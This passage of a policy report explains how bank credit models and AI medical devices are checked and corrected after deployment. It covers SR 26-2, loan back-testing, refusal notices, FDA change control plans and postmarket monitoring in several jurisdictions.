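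Once loans begin to mature, the bank can do outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened. One form is back-testing. According to the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), or SR 11-7, a back-test uses a period that the developers did not use to build the model, and its frequency should match the forecast horizon. For this model, each result takes a year.

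Suppose a bank makes 5,000 loans a quarter and its model predicts that 4% of them, or 200, will default. The bank has decided in advance to accept a count within 20% of the prediction, or 160 to 240 defaults. Four successive quarterly groups of loans produce 215, 250, 262 and 270 defaults, so the last three are outside that range. If loans defaulted independently, chance would typically move the count by about 14, and 270 would be far too many to explain by chance. But defaults tend to rise together when the economy weakens, so the bank can't yet conclude that the model is wrong. By the time the bank sees the first breach, it has made another 20,000 loans with the same model.

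The right correction depends on the cause. If defaults in the latest group are about 35% too high at every level of predicted risk, the bank can recalibrate by multiplying each estimate by 1.35. The model still ranks applicants in the same order, but the bank now also refuses everyone whose old estimate was between 5.9% and 8%. If most of the extra defaults come from customers of a new loan broker, recalibration would penalise everyone else, and the bank may need to redevelop the model with better information about those customers. While the team investigates, the bank can apply an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output, such as a higher risk estimate for loans from that broker.

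All three remedies respond to a model that was too generous. The back-test prompts no similar correction when a model is too strict, because refused applicants have no repayment record. If loan officers sometimes override the model and approve people it would refuse, those loans provide some of the missing evidence. The attachment to the 2011 guidance treated frequent or successful overrides as a sign that a model might need revision. It also recommended early-warning measures for models with long horizons, and a lender could use missed first payments as one such measure. SR 26-2 contains neither discussion, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Banks may still use both methods, and the new text keeps the general advice to monitor changes in products, clients and markets between back-tests.

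### Effective challenge, audit and bought models

A breach in a back-test leads to a correction only if somebody insists on one. Suppose the analyst who finds the 270 defaults reports to the head of consumer lending, whose bonus depends on the number of loans. The analyst may describe the result as a temporary effect of the economy, and the head of lending has a financial reason to agree. Supervisors try to prevent this through "effective challenge", critical review by experts who can also bring about changes.

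In 2011 the agencies wrote that effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". SR 26-2, the 2026 version, calls for expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to bring about change. The 2011 text also said that validation should generally be done by staff who neither develop nor use the model and have no stake in the outcome. Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk department.

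The change is defensible because a separate validation unit that lacks the skill to understand a machine-learning model provides little challenge, and a smaller bank may have only two people who understand it. But the analyst's difficulty in the example has nothing to do with skill. Rigour is also harder for an outsider to verify than a reporting line, which is visible on an organisation chart. The requirement for standing matters most for correction, because it gives the reviewer some of the practical power needed to get a system corrected.

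Internal auditors check whether this process works, and generally don't repeat the validation. They might check the loan model's file for the date someone reported the first breach, the committee's response and proof that staff made the agreed change. Such an audit is useful if the process has broken down, but it could well miss the problem if everyone followed the process and still accepted a bad explanation.

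Many banks buy models instead of building them, and the vendor may refuse to disclose its code or training data. Under both versions of the guidance, the bank still has to validate what it buys. It can ask the vendor for development evidence and test results, and it can compare the model's scores with its own customers' repayments. This comparison would show if defaults were too high, but it may not show why, and only the vendor can redevelop the model. Hospitals can similarly measure the Epic sepsis model's performance without seeing how Epic built it. The agencies are also revising their wider guidance on suppliers, and in November 2026 they gave the public more time to comment, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

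### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the 1997 credit scoring instructions and the OCC's handbook for examining models. The new guidance keeps the parts of the procedure, but its wording is looser almost everywhere.

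| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks addressed | All supervised banks, in proportion to size and use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex methods, and no longer those based on mathematical theory alone |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
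| Results persistently outside tolerance | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "is warranted" | The same steps "may be warranted" |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |
| A bank that does not comply | Banks "should ensure" that their policies are consistent with the guidance | No supervisory criticism |

A bank below the $30 billion line may still find the guidance relevant if it relies heavily on complex models, but otherwise the agencies leave it to its own internal controls. The narrower definition of a model affects large banks too. Many lenders combine a statistical score with fixed rules, such as refusing anyone who has been self-employed for less than two years. A rule that isn't based on statistical, economic or financial theory now falls outside the guidance, even if it turns away more people than the score does.

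The biggest change is to the consequences of non-compliance. The agencies state that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. The scope of this exception depends on the meaning of "unsafe or unsound", which the OCC and the FDIC defined in a joint rule four months later.

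The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains that a practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation to count as unsafe or unsound under the rule. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances or, if continued, be likely to do so or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. Examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that a bank fix a problem, only for an actual violation of law, material harm that has already occurred, or harm they could reasonably expect. For anything less, they can offer a "supervisory observation", which the bank is free to ignore.

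The rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

For example, the four groups of loans in the loan model produced 197 more defaults than predicted. If each defaulted loan was for $10,000 and the bank lost 60% of it, the extra losses come to about $1.2 million. An examiner would struggle to call that material for a bank with $50 billion in assets, even though the rule sets a lower bar for riskier banks. Even if the bank's managers had ignored three breaches in a row, the examiner could probably only make an observation, unless the same failing affected larger portfolios or broke a law.

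### The agencies' reasons and the critics' case

The agencies give three reasons for replacing SR 11-7: their supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. According to Orrick, the industry feedback included a complaint that examiners had applied the old guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate every model annually. Banks had not asked the agencies to withdraw the guidance. In an October 2025 letter, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, called it an effective foundation for managing model risk and asked the government to clarify it so that banks could adopt AI more easily.

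The head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, gave a broader reason for the August rule in a news release (OCC, 2026), arguing that examiners should put material financial risks and substantive violations of law ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. But model risk management consists largely of policies, process and documentation, which are meant to reveal a faulty model before it does material harm. A standard based on financial harm makes it hard for examiners to intervene that early. Requiring too much documentation also carries a risk, because validators who spend their time completing annual files for trivial models have less time for the important ones. Neither the agencies nor their critics have published figures showing which problem is bigger.

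The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces SR 11-7 to the financial crisis of 2008, when banks trusted risk models that underestimated how much losses would move together. The article accepts that the old guidance suited large language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed the framework for such models without replacing it. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test these models, and that each bank will have to devise its own answer. A later American Banker piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also argues that banks must still deal with the risks.

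The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop the limits on supervisory criticism because they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks, Law360 reports in *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The request concerns the whole system of supervision more than credit models, but it identifies the main weakness of the new arrangement, which is that an examiner who finds a problem early may have no power to demand a correction.

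### The gap for generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with some freedom to choose its actions. The agencies excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to rely on their general risk management instead. In May 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that such rapid change calls for guidance that can adapt (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

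The exclusion can leave part of a credit decision outside SR 26-2. Suppose the bank adds a language model that reads applicants' bank statements and writes a summary for the loan officer. The summary omits a regular source of income, and the officer refuses the loan. SR 26-2 covers the statistical model that produced the risk estimate but not the language model that made the mistake. A back-test of the risk estimate would not find the mistake either, because the bank never made the loan.

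In April the agencies announced that they would soon issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. It is unclear whether they did. By June, examiners had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). By October, regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

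The OCC then acted on its own, issuing *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November that introduced a framework for examiners who evaluate generative and agentic systems. "Super intelligence" here means AI, following an executive order of September 2026 that changed the government's term. The framework (OCC, 2026) covers credit decisions as well as uses such as payments and fraud detection. Its 16 components include testing, performance monitoring, vendor risk and independent challenge, so it restores much of the familiar procedure for the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

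The OCC suggests classifying each use by the consequences of failure, the system's freedom to act and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. For the language model in the example, the bank might have a person approve each summary before anyone uses it, which the OCC calls a human in the loop. It might instead have a human on the loop, who watches the system as it runs and can step in. Both arrangements depend on the person noticing the missing income, which is hard to do from the summary alone.

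The framework gives examiners questions to ask. A summary by a third law firm, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), stresses that it creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. The framework applies only to OCC examiners. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have a separate set of questions, documents and risk tiers, which their umbrella group published in September.

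People disagree about whether more is needed. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, thinks examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely (Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*). The agencies excluded agentic AI, and a group of attorneys general wants Congress to move in the opposite direction (Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Examiners may well have enough tools to find a fault, but their power to make a bank act on it still depends mostly on the August rule.

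### Canada, the United Kingdom and Singapore

Canada, by contrast, has chosen a broad scope. OSFI published the final version of Guideline E-23 on 11 September 2025 (Blakes, *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management*), and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, in proportion to their size and risk. Its definition of a model includes AI methods and judgemental assumptions that turn inputs into results, so it would cover the language model that summarises bank statements. Some consultation respondents wanted a narrower definition, but OSFI replied that it had deliberately kept it broad.

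E-23 is also more specific about what should trigger a correction. People independent of the developers should review a model again when it breaches a performance threshold, its data change significantly or it is modified. The bank should set the thresholds and plan for the model to fail or become unavailable. It should keep a retired model for a time as a benchmark or fallback. Planning for failure and keeping a fallback address a problem from the first section, where a hospital committee had the authority to suspend a system but no safe way of working without it.

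The guideline still leaves much to the bank's discretion. OSFI calls it principles-based, and a bank may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has other safeguards or can justify the decision. A Canadian bank could therefore record the three breaches in the loan model, explain them and keep using it. The difference is that OSFI can judge the explanation against an expectation it has stated.

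The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises banks in the United Kingdom. Its supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The statement's five principles cover the identification and rating of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. The authority chose to apply these principles to AI rather than write separate ones. It expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework, so that supervisors know whom to question if a breach is ignored.

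In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on guidelines specifically about AI. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. The rating would determine how strictly the institution tests and monitors the system. The proposal addresses many of the same risks as the OCC's framework for examiners, but it is written for the institutions themselves.

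### Telling a refused applicant why

Bank supervision protects applicants only indirectly, but US credit law gives them a right to learn why they were refused. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses a consumer must normally notify them within 30 days and either state the specific principal reasons or tell them how to request those reasons. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not an acceptable reason. The official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, but the lender must include a principal reason even if it would look odd to the applicant.

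With a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor, a lender can find the reasons for a refusal by subtraction. If an applicant gets 20 points for length of credit history and 35 for use of existing credit limits, and applicants who only just passed averaged 40 and 45, the shortfalls are 20 and 10 points, so length of credit history is the main reason. The commentary also allows lenders to compare the applicant with all applicants. If their averages are 45 and 65, the shortfalls become 25 and 30, and use of credit limits becomes the main reason. Either method is lawful, and the applicant sees the result of only one.

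A machine-learning model has no points to subtract, because the effect of one factor can depend on another. Many lenders therefore use methods such as Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. Suppose the loan model predicts a 4% risk of default for a typical approved borrower. Changing only the use of credit limits to match the refused applicant's raises the predicted risk to 6%, and changing only the credit history raises it to 5%. Changing both raises it to 15%, above the bank's cut-off of 8%.

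Use of credit limits adds two percentage points if it is counted first and ten if it is counted second, an average of six. Credit history adds one point if counted first and nine if counted second, an average of five. Together they account for the whole 11-point difference, and the lender lists use of credit limits first and credit history second. The notice is accurate, but it omits the useful fact that fixing either problem would have been enough, since either one alone would have left the estimate below 8%. Regulation B does not require the lender to explain how a factor counted against the applicant.

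These methods become less reliable when factors overlap. If income and type of employment carry much the same information, the share of the decision attributed to each may depend on technical choices in the calculation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency that writes Regulation B, told lenders in 2022 that they must give specific and accurate reasons however complex their models are. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on that advice or on whether a bank supervisor classes the system as a model. In the earlier example, a lender that refused someone because of an AI-written summary would still have to give that person the real reasons.

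A notice is most useful for exposing wrong data. If it lists missed payments, an applicant who has never missed one has good reason to suspect an error. A lender that relied on a credit report must name the agency that supplied it, so the applicant can get the report and dispute the entry. The notice is much less useful when the data are right but the model is wrong. A market trader may learn that "type of employment" led to the refusal, and that may be an accurate account of the model's decision. To show that the model was mistaken, the trader would need other traders' repayment records, which don't exist if the bank refuses them all.

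The bank has all the notices, so it could learn more from them together than any applicant could from one. If the share of refusals citing "type of employment" rose from 5% to 20% in a month, staff would have reason to check for a broken data feed or a change in who was applying. Regulation B requires the bank to keep records of its decisions, but not to look for such patterns.

Fair-lending tests look for patterns across applicants. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender can be liable if a neutral-looking policy falls much more heavily on a group such as women or Black applicants, and the lender either cannot justify the policy or could meet the same need with a less harmful one. This gives banks a reason to compare refusal rates between groups and search for alternative models. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to remove this form of liability from Regulation B. Intentional discrimination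 and failing to give reasons for a refusal would remain illegal. But lenders would have less legal reason to look for unequal patterns across thousands of applicants, which individual notices can't reveal.

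## Medical device rules and registers: how AI is updated and watched after approval

A company that sells diagnostic software to US hospitals often needs permission to update it, whereas a bank can recalibrate its credit model without asking its supervisor first. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device as it stood when the company submitted it. This protects patients from untested updates, but it also delays repairs to a model that has begun to fail. Since December 2022, US law has provided a partial solution, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which the manufacturer describes certain future changes when it applies to sell the device and the FDA authorises them in advance. The evidence on these arrangements comes from legal texts, official guidance and studies that count entries in public databases. It shows what manufacturers may do and how many have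 asked to do it, but little about what happens to patients.

### A fixed approval and a changing model

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, mostly for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Most came through 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the 510(k) route often requires no clinical trial. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, and new kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use a third route, De Novo.

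Whichever route it took, the manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Such changes are rare for an infusion pump, but retraining a model can alter every output a little, so a manufacturer that wants to keep up with drift may have to apply repeatedly. During each review, hospitals keep using a version that the manufacturer already knows is worse. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting the time the manufacturer takes to answer questions.

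If the software could update itself freely, a hospital could end up with a model that nobody had tested. The Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank, argues that AI still needs testing before sale, but that this testing is no longer enough, because some failures appear only after many small changes in the data or in rare cases.

The FDA proposed change control plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law three years later. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA kept these parts when it reissued the guidance in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that does not follow it has to persuade the agency some other way.

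### A change control plan for a patient monitor

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that monitors signals such as the electrocardiogram and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms, while keeping its sensitivity, the share of real episodes it detects, within a set margin of the original's. The FDA uses letters instead of numbers, so suppose the original has a sensitivity of 90% and 40 false alarms per 100 patient-days, and the margin is three percentage points.

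In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the new version must reach. Each change should be specific enough to test, such as "retrain on more data of the same types to lower the false-alarm rate, with sensitivity no more than three points below the original," rather than "improve the model." The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the software, whether updates will install automatically, and whether every hospital gets the same version. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes.

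The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, evaluate and release the model. The developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The protocol also specifies what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a sign of drift, and sets the acceptance criteria in advance.

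Suppose the manufacturer runs both versions on the same 1,000 recorded episodes. The original detects 900. The retrained model detects 890, missing 40 that the original caught and catching 30 that the original missed. Its sensitivity is one percentage point lower, and after allowing for chance (a 95% confidence interval), the true loss could be as large as 2.6 points, which is still within the margin. If false alarms have also fallen to 28 per 100 patient-days, and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, the manufacturer can release the update. With only 200 episodes and the same proportions, the loss could be as large as 4.7 points, and the model would fail. A small manufacturer may therefore have too little data to show that a good update meets the requirements.

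The FDA wants each new version compared with both the original device and the previous version. If each were compared only with the previous version, three updates that each lowered sensitivity by two percentage points would all pass, and sensitivity would fall from 90% to 84%. The second update would fail a comparison with the original because sensitivity would have dropped by four points.

If the retrained model misses its targets, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release the change. It may test again if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. Retesting is sensible when a file was corrupt, but the manufacturer decides what caused its own failure, and every further test on the same data is another chance to pass by luck. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent bias when they reuse test data and whether they will have criteria for rolling back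 an update that goes wrong.

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias, and how the changes affect one another. A change can seriously harm a small group of patients while barely affecting average performance. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 episodes involve patients with pacemakers, and the retrained model detects 30 of these instead of 45, with no other changes in detection. Sensitivity for these patients falls from 90% to 60%, but overall sensitivity falls by only 1.5 points, so the update passes. The assessment should identify such groups in advance so that the protocol can test them separately.

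Users also need to know about updates. The FDA recommends that the label state that the device uses machine learning, that it has an authorised update plan, and that updates may change its performance. After an update, the label should give the device's current performance, the data behind the change and how the manufacturer made it, apart from trade secrets. Without this information, nurses who have learned that most of a monitor's alarms are false may keep ignoring them after an update has made the monitor more reliable. A hospital that tracks its alarm rate also needs the date of the update, or it may mistake the effect of a new version for a change in its patients.

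### Changes outside the plan

The FDA's examples include changes that a plan covers and others that need a new application.

| Device | Change | New application? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining reduces false alarms, and sensitivity stays within the margin | No |
| Patient monitor | The retrained model can also predict instability before it starts, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this | Yes |
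| Skin-lesion software | It runs on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specification | No |
| Skin-lesion software | It uses images from a thermographic camera | Yes |
| Skin-lesion software | Patients use it themselves and learn whether to see a dermatologist | Yes |
| Ventilator software | Planned retraining improves its settings for one group of patients at particular sites | No |

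The plan contained no method for testing the predictions the monitor learns to make, and feedback effects make them harder to test than they seem. Without such a test, the monitor looks like a pure improvement, since it detects as many episodes as before with no more false alarms.

A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer doesn't follow the planned method, for example if it skips testing on separate data. The change will then probably need a new application. If the manufacturer releases the update anyway, the device generally counts as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seek a court order or have the device seized. US bank examiners have no comparable power over a lender that merely departs from the model risk guidance.

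However, the FDA may not learn of a breach quickly. The manufacturer documents each planned update in its own files, and the FDA receives a summary only if the manufacturer later submits a new application. Even then, the FDA doesn't intend to review those updates again.

A plan also does not require the manufacturer to improve anything. A manufacturer that never uses its plan has not violated it, so the monitor in the example could keep producing 40 false alarms per 100 patient-days for years. The plan removes a legal obstacle to correction, but someone still has to notice the problem and want to fix it.

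### What the register studies found

Few manufacturers have obtained a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek of Washington University School of Medicine and colleagues searched FDA databases and found 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43, or 5.4%, had a plan. The FDA authorised the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023.

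Dabek's team then checked each plan for four elements, counting notice to users separately from the protocol. They found a list of modifications in 90% of the plans, a protocol in 83%, a notification plan in 74% and an impact assessment in 72%. About 31 plans (72%) had all four. Of the plans that covered notification, 70% used changes to the label or instructions, 33% used messages in the software and 30% used direct correspondence. A revised label is easy to overlook on a busy ward, though 55% of these plans combined at least two methods.

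Evidence from patients is rarer still. Lunde (2026) searched ClinicalTrials.gov, a US register of trials, and PubMed, an index of medical papers, for entries matching the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 devices had a link to a registered prospective trial, and 12 had posted results. Three devices, or 0.2%, had a study that measured outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Most of the studies were observational, with small groups of similar patients.

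Lunde concludes that regulatory approval has outpaced clinical validation. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, more cautiously observes that authorisation and clinical validation establish different things. For example, a 510(k) clearance for software that flags possible strokes on scans may show that it finds them about as well as an earlier product. Whether patients get treated sooner and recover better depends on how the hospital responds to the flag.

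### What a register can miss

Dabek's team could examine only what the databases contain, and manufacturers may keep trade secrets out of the public documents, so some of the plans without a visible impact assessment may have one in the FDA's confidential files. This makes little difference to a hospital deciding whether to trust an update, because it can't read those files either.

The register of plans also doesn't show how often, if at all, the 43 manufacturers have updated their devices. It also omits failed attempts to obtain a plan. When a manufacturer cannot resolve the FDA's objections to a plan, the agency may authorise the device if the manufacturer withdraws the plan. The device then looks the same in the register as one whose manufacturer never requested a plan.

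Lunde's search could have missed trials that appear in other countries' registers or under a hospital's name for the software, but this is unlikely to change the result much. Even if the search found only one in ten of the outcome studies, the true figure would be about 30 devices, or 2.2%. A stronger reservation is that many devices don't need such a study. For example, software that sharpens a scan might reasonably be judged on image quality alone, so a failure rate based on all 1,357 devices would be too high.

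Registers also usually don't show how many devices are in use, which makes recalls hard to interpret. A study led by Johns Hopkins University found that publicly traded companies made or marketed 53% of AI devices but nearly all the recalled units, according to HealthExec's *Healthcare AI today*. The researchers suggest that investor pressure may contribute. But large companies also sell more units of each device, so one faulty update can lead to the recall of thousands.

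### Why so few manufacturers have a plan

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and conclude that unidentified barriers remain. Timing probably explains some of the low uptake. Congress created the legal basis only at the end of 2022 and the FDA finished its guidance two years later, so many companies designed the devices counted in 2023 and 2024 before they knew what a plan should contain. If this is the main reason, the share of new devices with a plan should rise steeply from 2025.

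Some manufacturers may have no use for a plan because they intend to leave the model unchanged, or to make only small changes that wouldn't require an application anyway. That would be harmless if the models stayed accurate, but a manufacturer that doesn't monitor its device could easily believe the model needs no update.

Other companies may find that the plan covers too little to justify the work. They have to specify and justify each change years ahead, and a plan generally can't cover new uses, which may be the changes they most want. The Bipartisan Policy Center has similarly complained about the limits on updating models and expanding their uses. For a company that expects one important update in three years, filing a second 510(k) could be simpler.

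A related explanation for the low uptake is that only large companies can afford the preparation. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that regulating AI over its whole life raises barriers to entry and concentrates the market. Dabek's results count somewhat against this explanation, since manufacturers with differing levels of experience had obtained plans. But the study could not include companies that gave up before applying.

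Later applications could help distinguish between these explanations. If many manufacturers without a plan had submitted new 510(k)s just to retrain the same model, a plan would have saved them work, so cost or unfamiliarity would more likely explain why they lacked one. If they had submitted none, the next step would be to check whether the models really needed no retraining.

### The FDA's move towards monitoring

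Since a plan doesn't oblige anyone to look for errors, the FDA has also begun work on monitoring after sale. In January 2025 it published 67 pages of draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The draft suggests that manufacturers have a monitoring plan with procedures for detecting changes in performance, finding the causes and releasing corrections, according to the lawyers Yoo and Bailey in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. This comes close to a full correction process, but the guidance is still a draft. The final version, once on the FDA's second-priority list, is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

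In 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and how to detect and correct changes, with responses due by 1 December. The agency wrote in its paper that manufacturers mostly test their devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which poorly predict how the devices will behave in a changing hospital, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's summary, *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*.

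The replies differed over whether monitoring needs new rules. AMIA, the medical informatics association, supported continuous monitoring and wanted institutions to share data, according to its *Washington Download* (2025). Industry groups and the device maker Olympus preferred to rely on the quality systems that manufacturers must already have, including their procedures for complaints and faulty products, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Using existing systems avoids duplicate paperwork, and manufacturers can build active monitoring into them. But complaints alone would be a poor way to detect drift because they rarely reveal missed cases, as with the first Epic sepsis model.

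Manufacturers also have trouble monitoring their devices alone because hospitals hold the outcome data. On 3 December 2026, ECRI, a nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, announced that the FDA had hired it to monitor how AI devices perform in practice (ECRI, 2026). *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will form an advisory group of US hospitals and use 12 months of data from devices in service to produce public dashboards and independent evaluations. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027. If data collection starts only then, a full year of results will not be available before spring 2028.

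Pooling data would allow comparisons that no single hospital can make. If a device's performance declines at one hospital but not at nine others, the cause is probably local, whereas a decline at all ten in the week of an update suggests the manufacturer is responsible. But the hospitals that volunteer may have better data and more staff than the rest, and slow drift may not show within 12 months. The project will also face the usual problems with outcome labels, so it will need to record how staff responded to each output.

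When a dashboard shows that a device is faulty, someone still has to withdraw it. At a conference in November, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to intervene, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). A ward may need one person who can override an output immediately and another who decides whether to suspend the device across the unit and when it is safe to restart. Schabacker also said that ECRI had opened its problem-reporting network to AI, but he gave no value or timetable for the contract.

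The FDA does not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August on how to assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### Monitoring in the United Kingdom and the European Union

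In Great Britain, manufacturers of all medical devices have faced stricter surveillance rules since June 2025. They need a surveillance plan for each device and must normally report a serious incident within 15 days instead of 30. In 2023, the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), agreed with its US and Canadian counterparts on principles for change control plans. In October 2026, US and UK regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

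The health service can also demand evidence as a buyer. Yesil reports that draft guidance in late 2026 would limit five AI tools for prostate imaging to a two-year trial period instead of full adoption. Such a condition can put pressure on makers that market approval does not, because they risk losing a large customer if the tools don't help. The trial depends on hospitals recording comparable results during the two years, including for patients whose scans the tools did not read.

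EU law requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device throughout its life. For software that informs diagnosis or treatment, they must generally also write a safety report at least every two years, and every year if the risk is higher. They must report a statistically significant rise in incidents, even minor ones, if it could alter the balance of benefit and risk. Such a rise could reveal drift if staff recognise the model's errors as incidents.

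The main change of 2026 is that manufacturers have had to enter new devices in Eudamed, the EU's register, since 28 May. The part of the register for reporting serious incidents did not become compulsory then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter device rules, including less frequent safety reports. The proposal would also let manufacturers agree some future changes with the body that certifies the device, much like a US plan. The EU's AI Act adds further duties for many of these devices.

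### Hospital AI outside the device rules

Much of the AI in a hospital is not listed in device registers. US law excludes administrative software, such as billing and scheduling tools, from the definition of a device. Device regulators therefore do not monitor how often these tools make errors, even though the errors can affect care. For example, if a clinic uses a model to predict which patients will miss their appointments and double-books those slots, the patients it wrongly flags will wait longer or get less time with the doctor.

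The law also excludes some software that advises clinicians. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the clinician must be able to review the basis for its advice without relying mainly on the software. The exclusion is based on the assumption that a clinician who can see the reasons for the advice will catch a mistake. This is plausible for a warning that two drugs interact, but less so for a score that combines a hundred entries in a patient's record.

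Developers have an incentive to stay on the unregulated side of this line. According to the Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services*, developers remove time-sensitive alerts and avoid giving specific probabilities so that their products don't count as devices. The foundation campaigns for lighter regulation, but the Bipartisan Policy Center also reports that some companies design products to escape the FDA's jurisdiction. Removing probabilities makes a model less useful. It also makes the model harder to correct, because a hospital can't check the calibration of a label such as "elevated risk".

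The rules are least settled for models that hospitals build for their own patients. Device law developed around companies that put products on the market, and hospitals rarely seek FDA authorisation for software they develop for their own use. It is uncertain how far the agency could require them to. In March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule on tests that laboratories design for their own use. Hospitals could try a similar argument, although software fits the definition of a device more easily than a laboratory's services do. The second Epic sepsis model is hard to classify as either a company's product or a hospital's own model, because Epic designs it and each hospital trains it on its own records.

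EU rules explicitly let a health institution make and use its own device without the usual certification if it has a quality system and doesn't transfer the device to another legal entity. The institution must still justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs, publish a declaration about the device, review experience from its use and correct problems. It doesn't have to send every update to an outside body, and it largely judges its own compliance unless an authority asks to see its documents.

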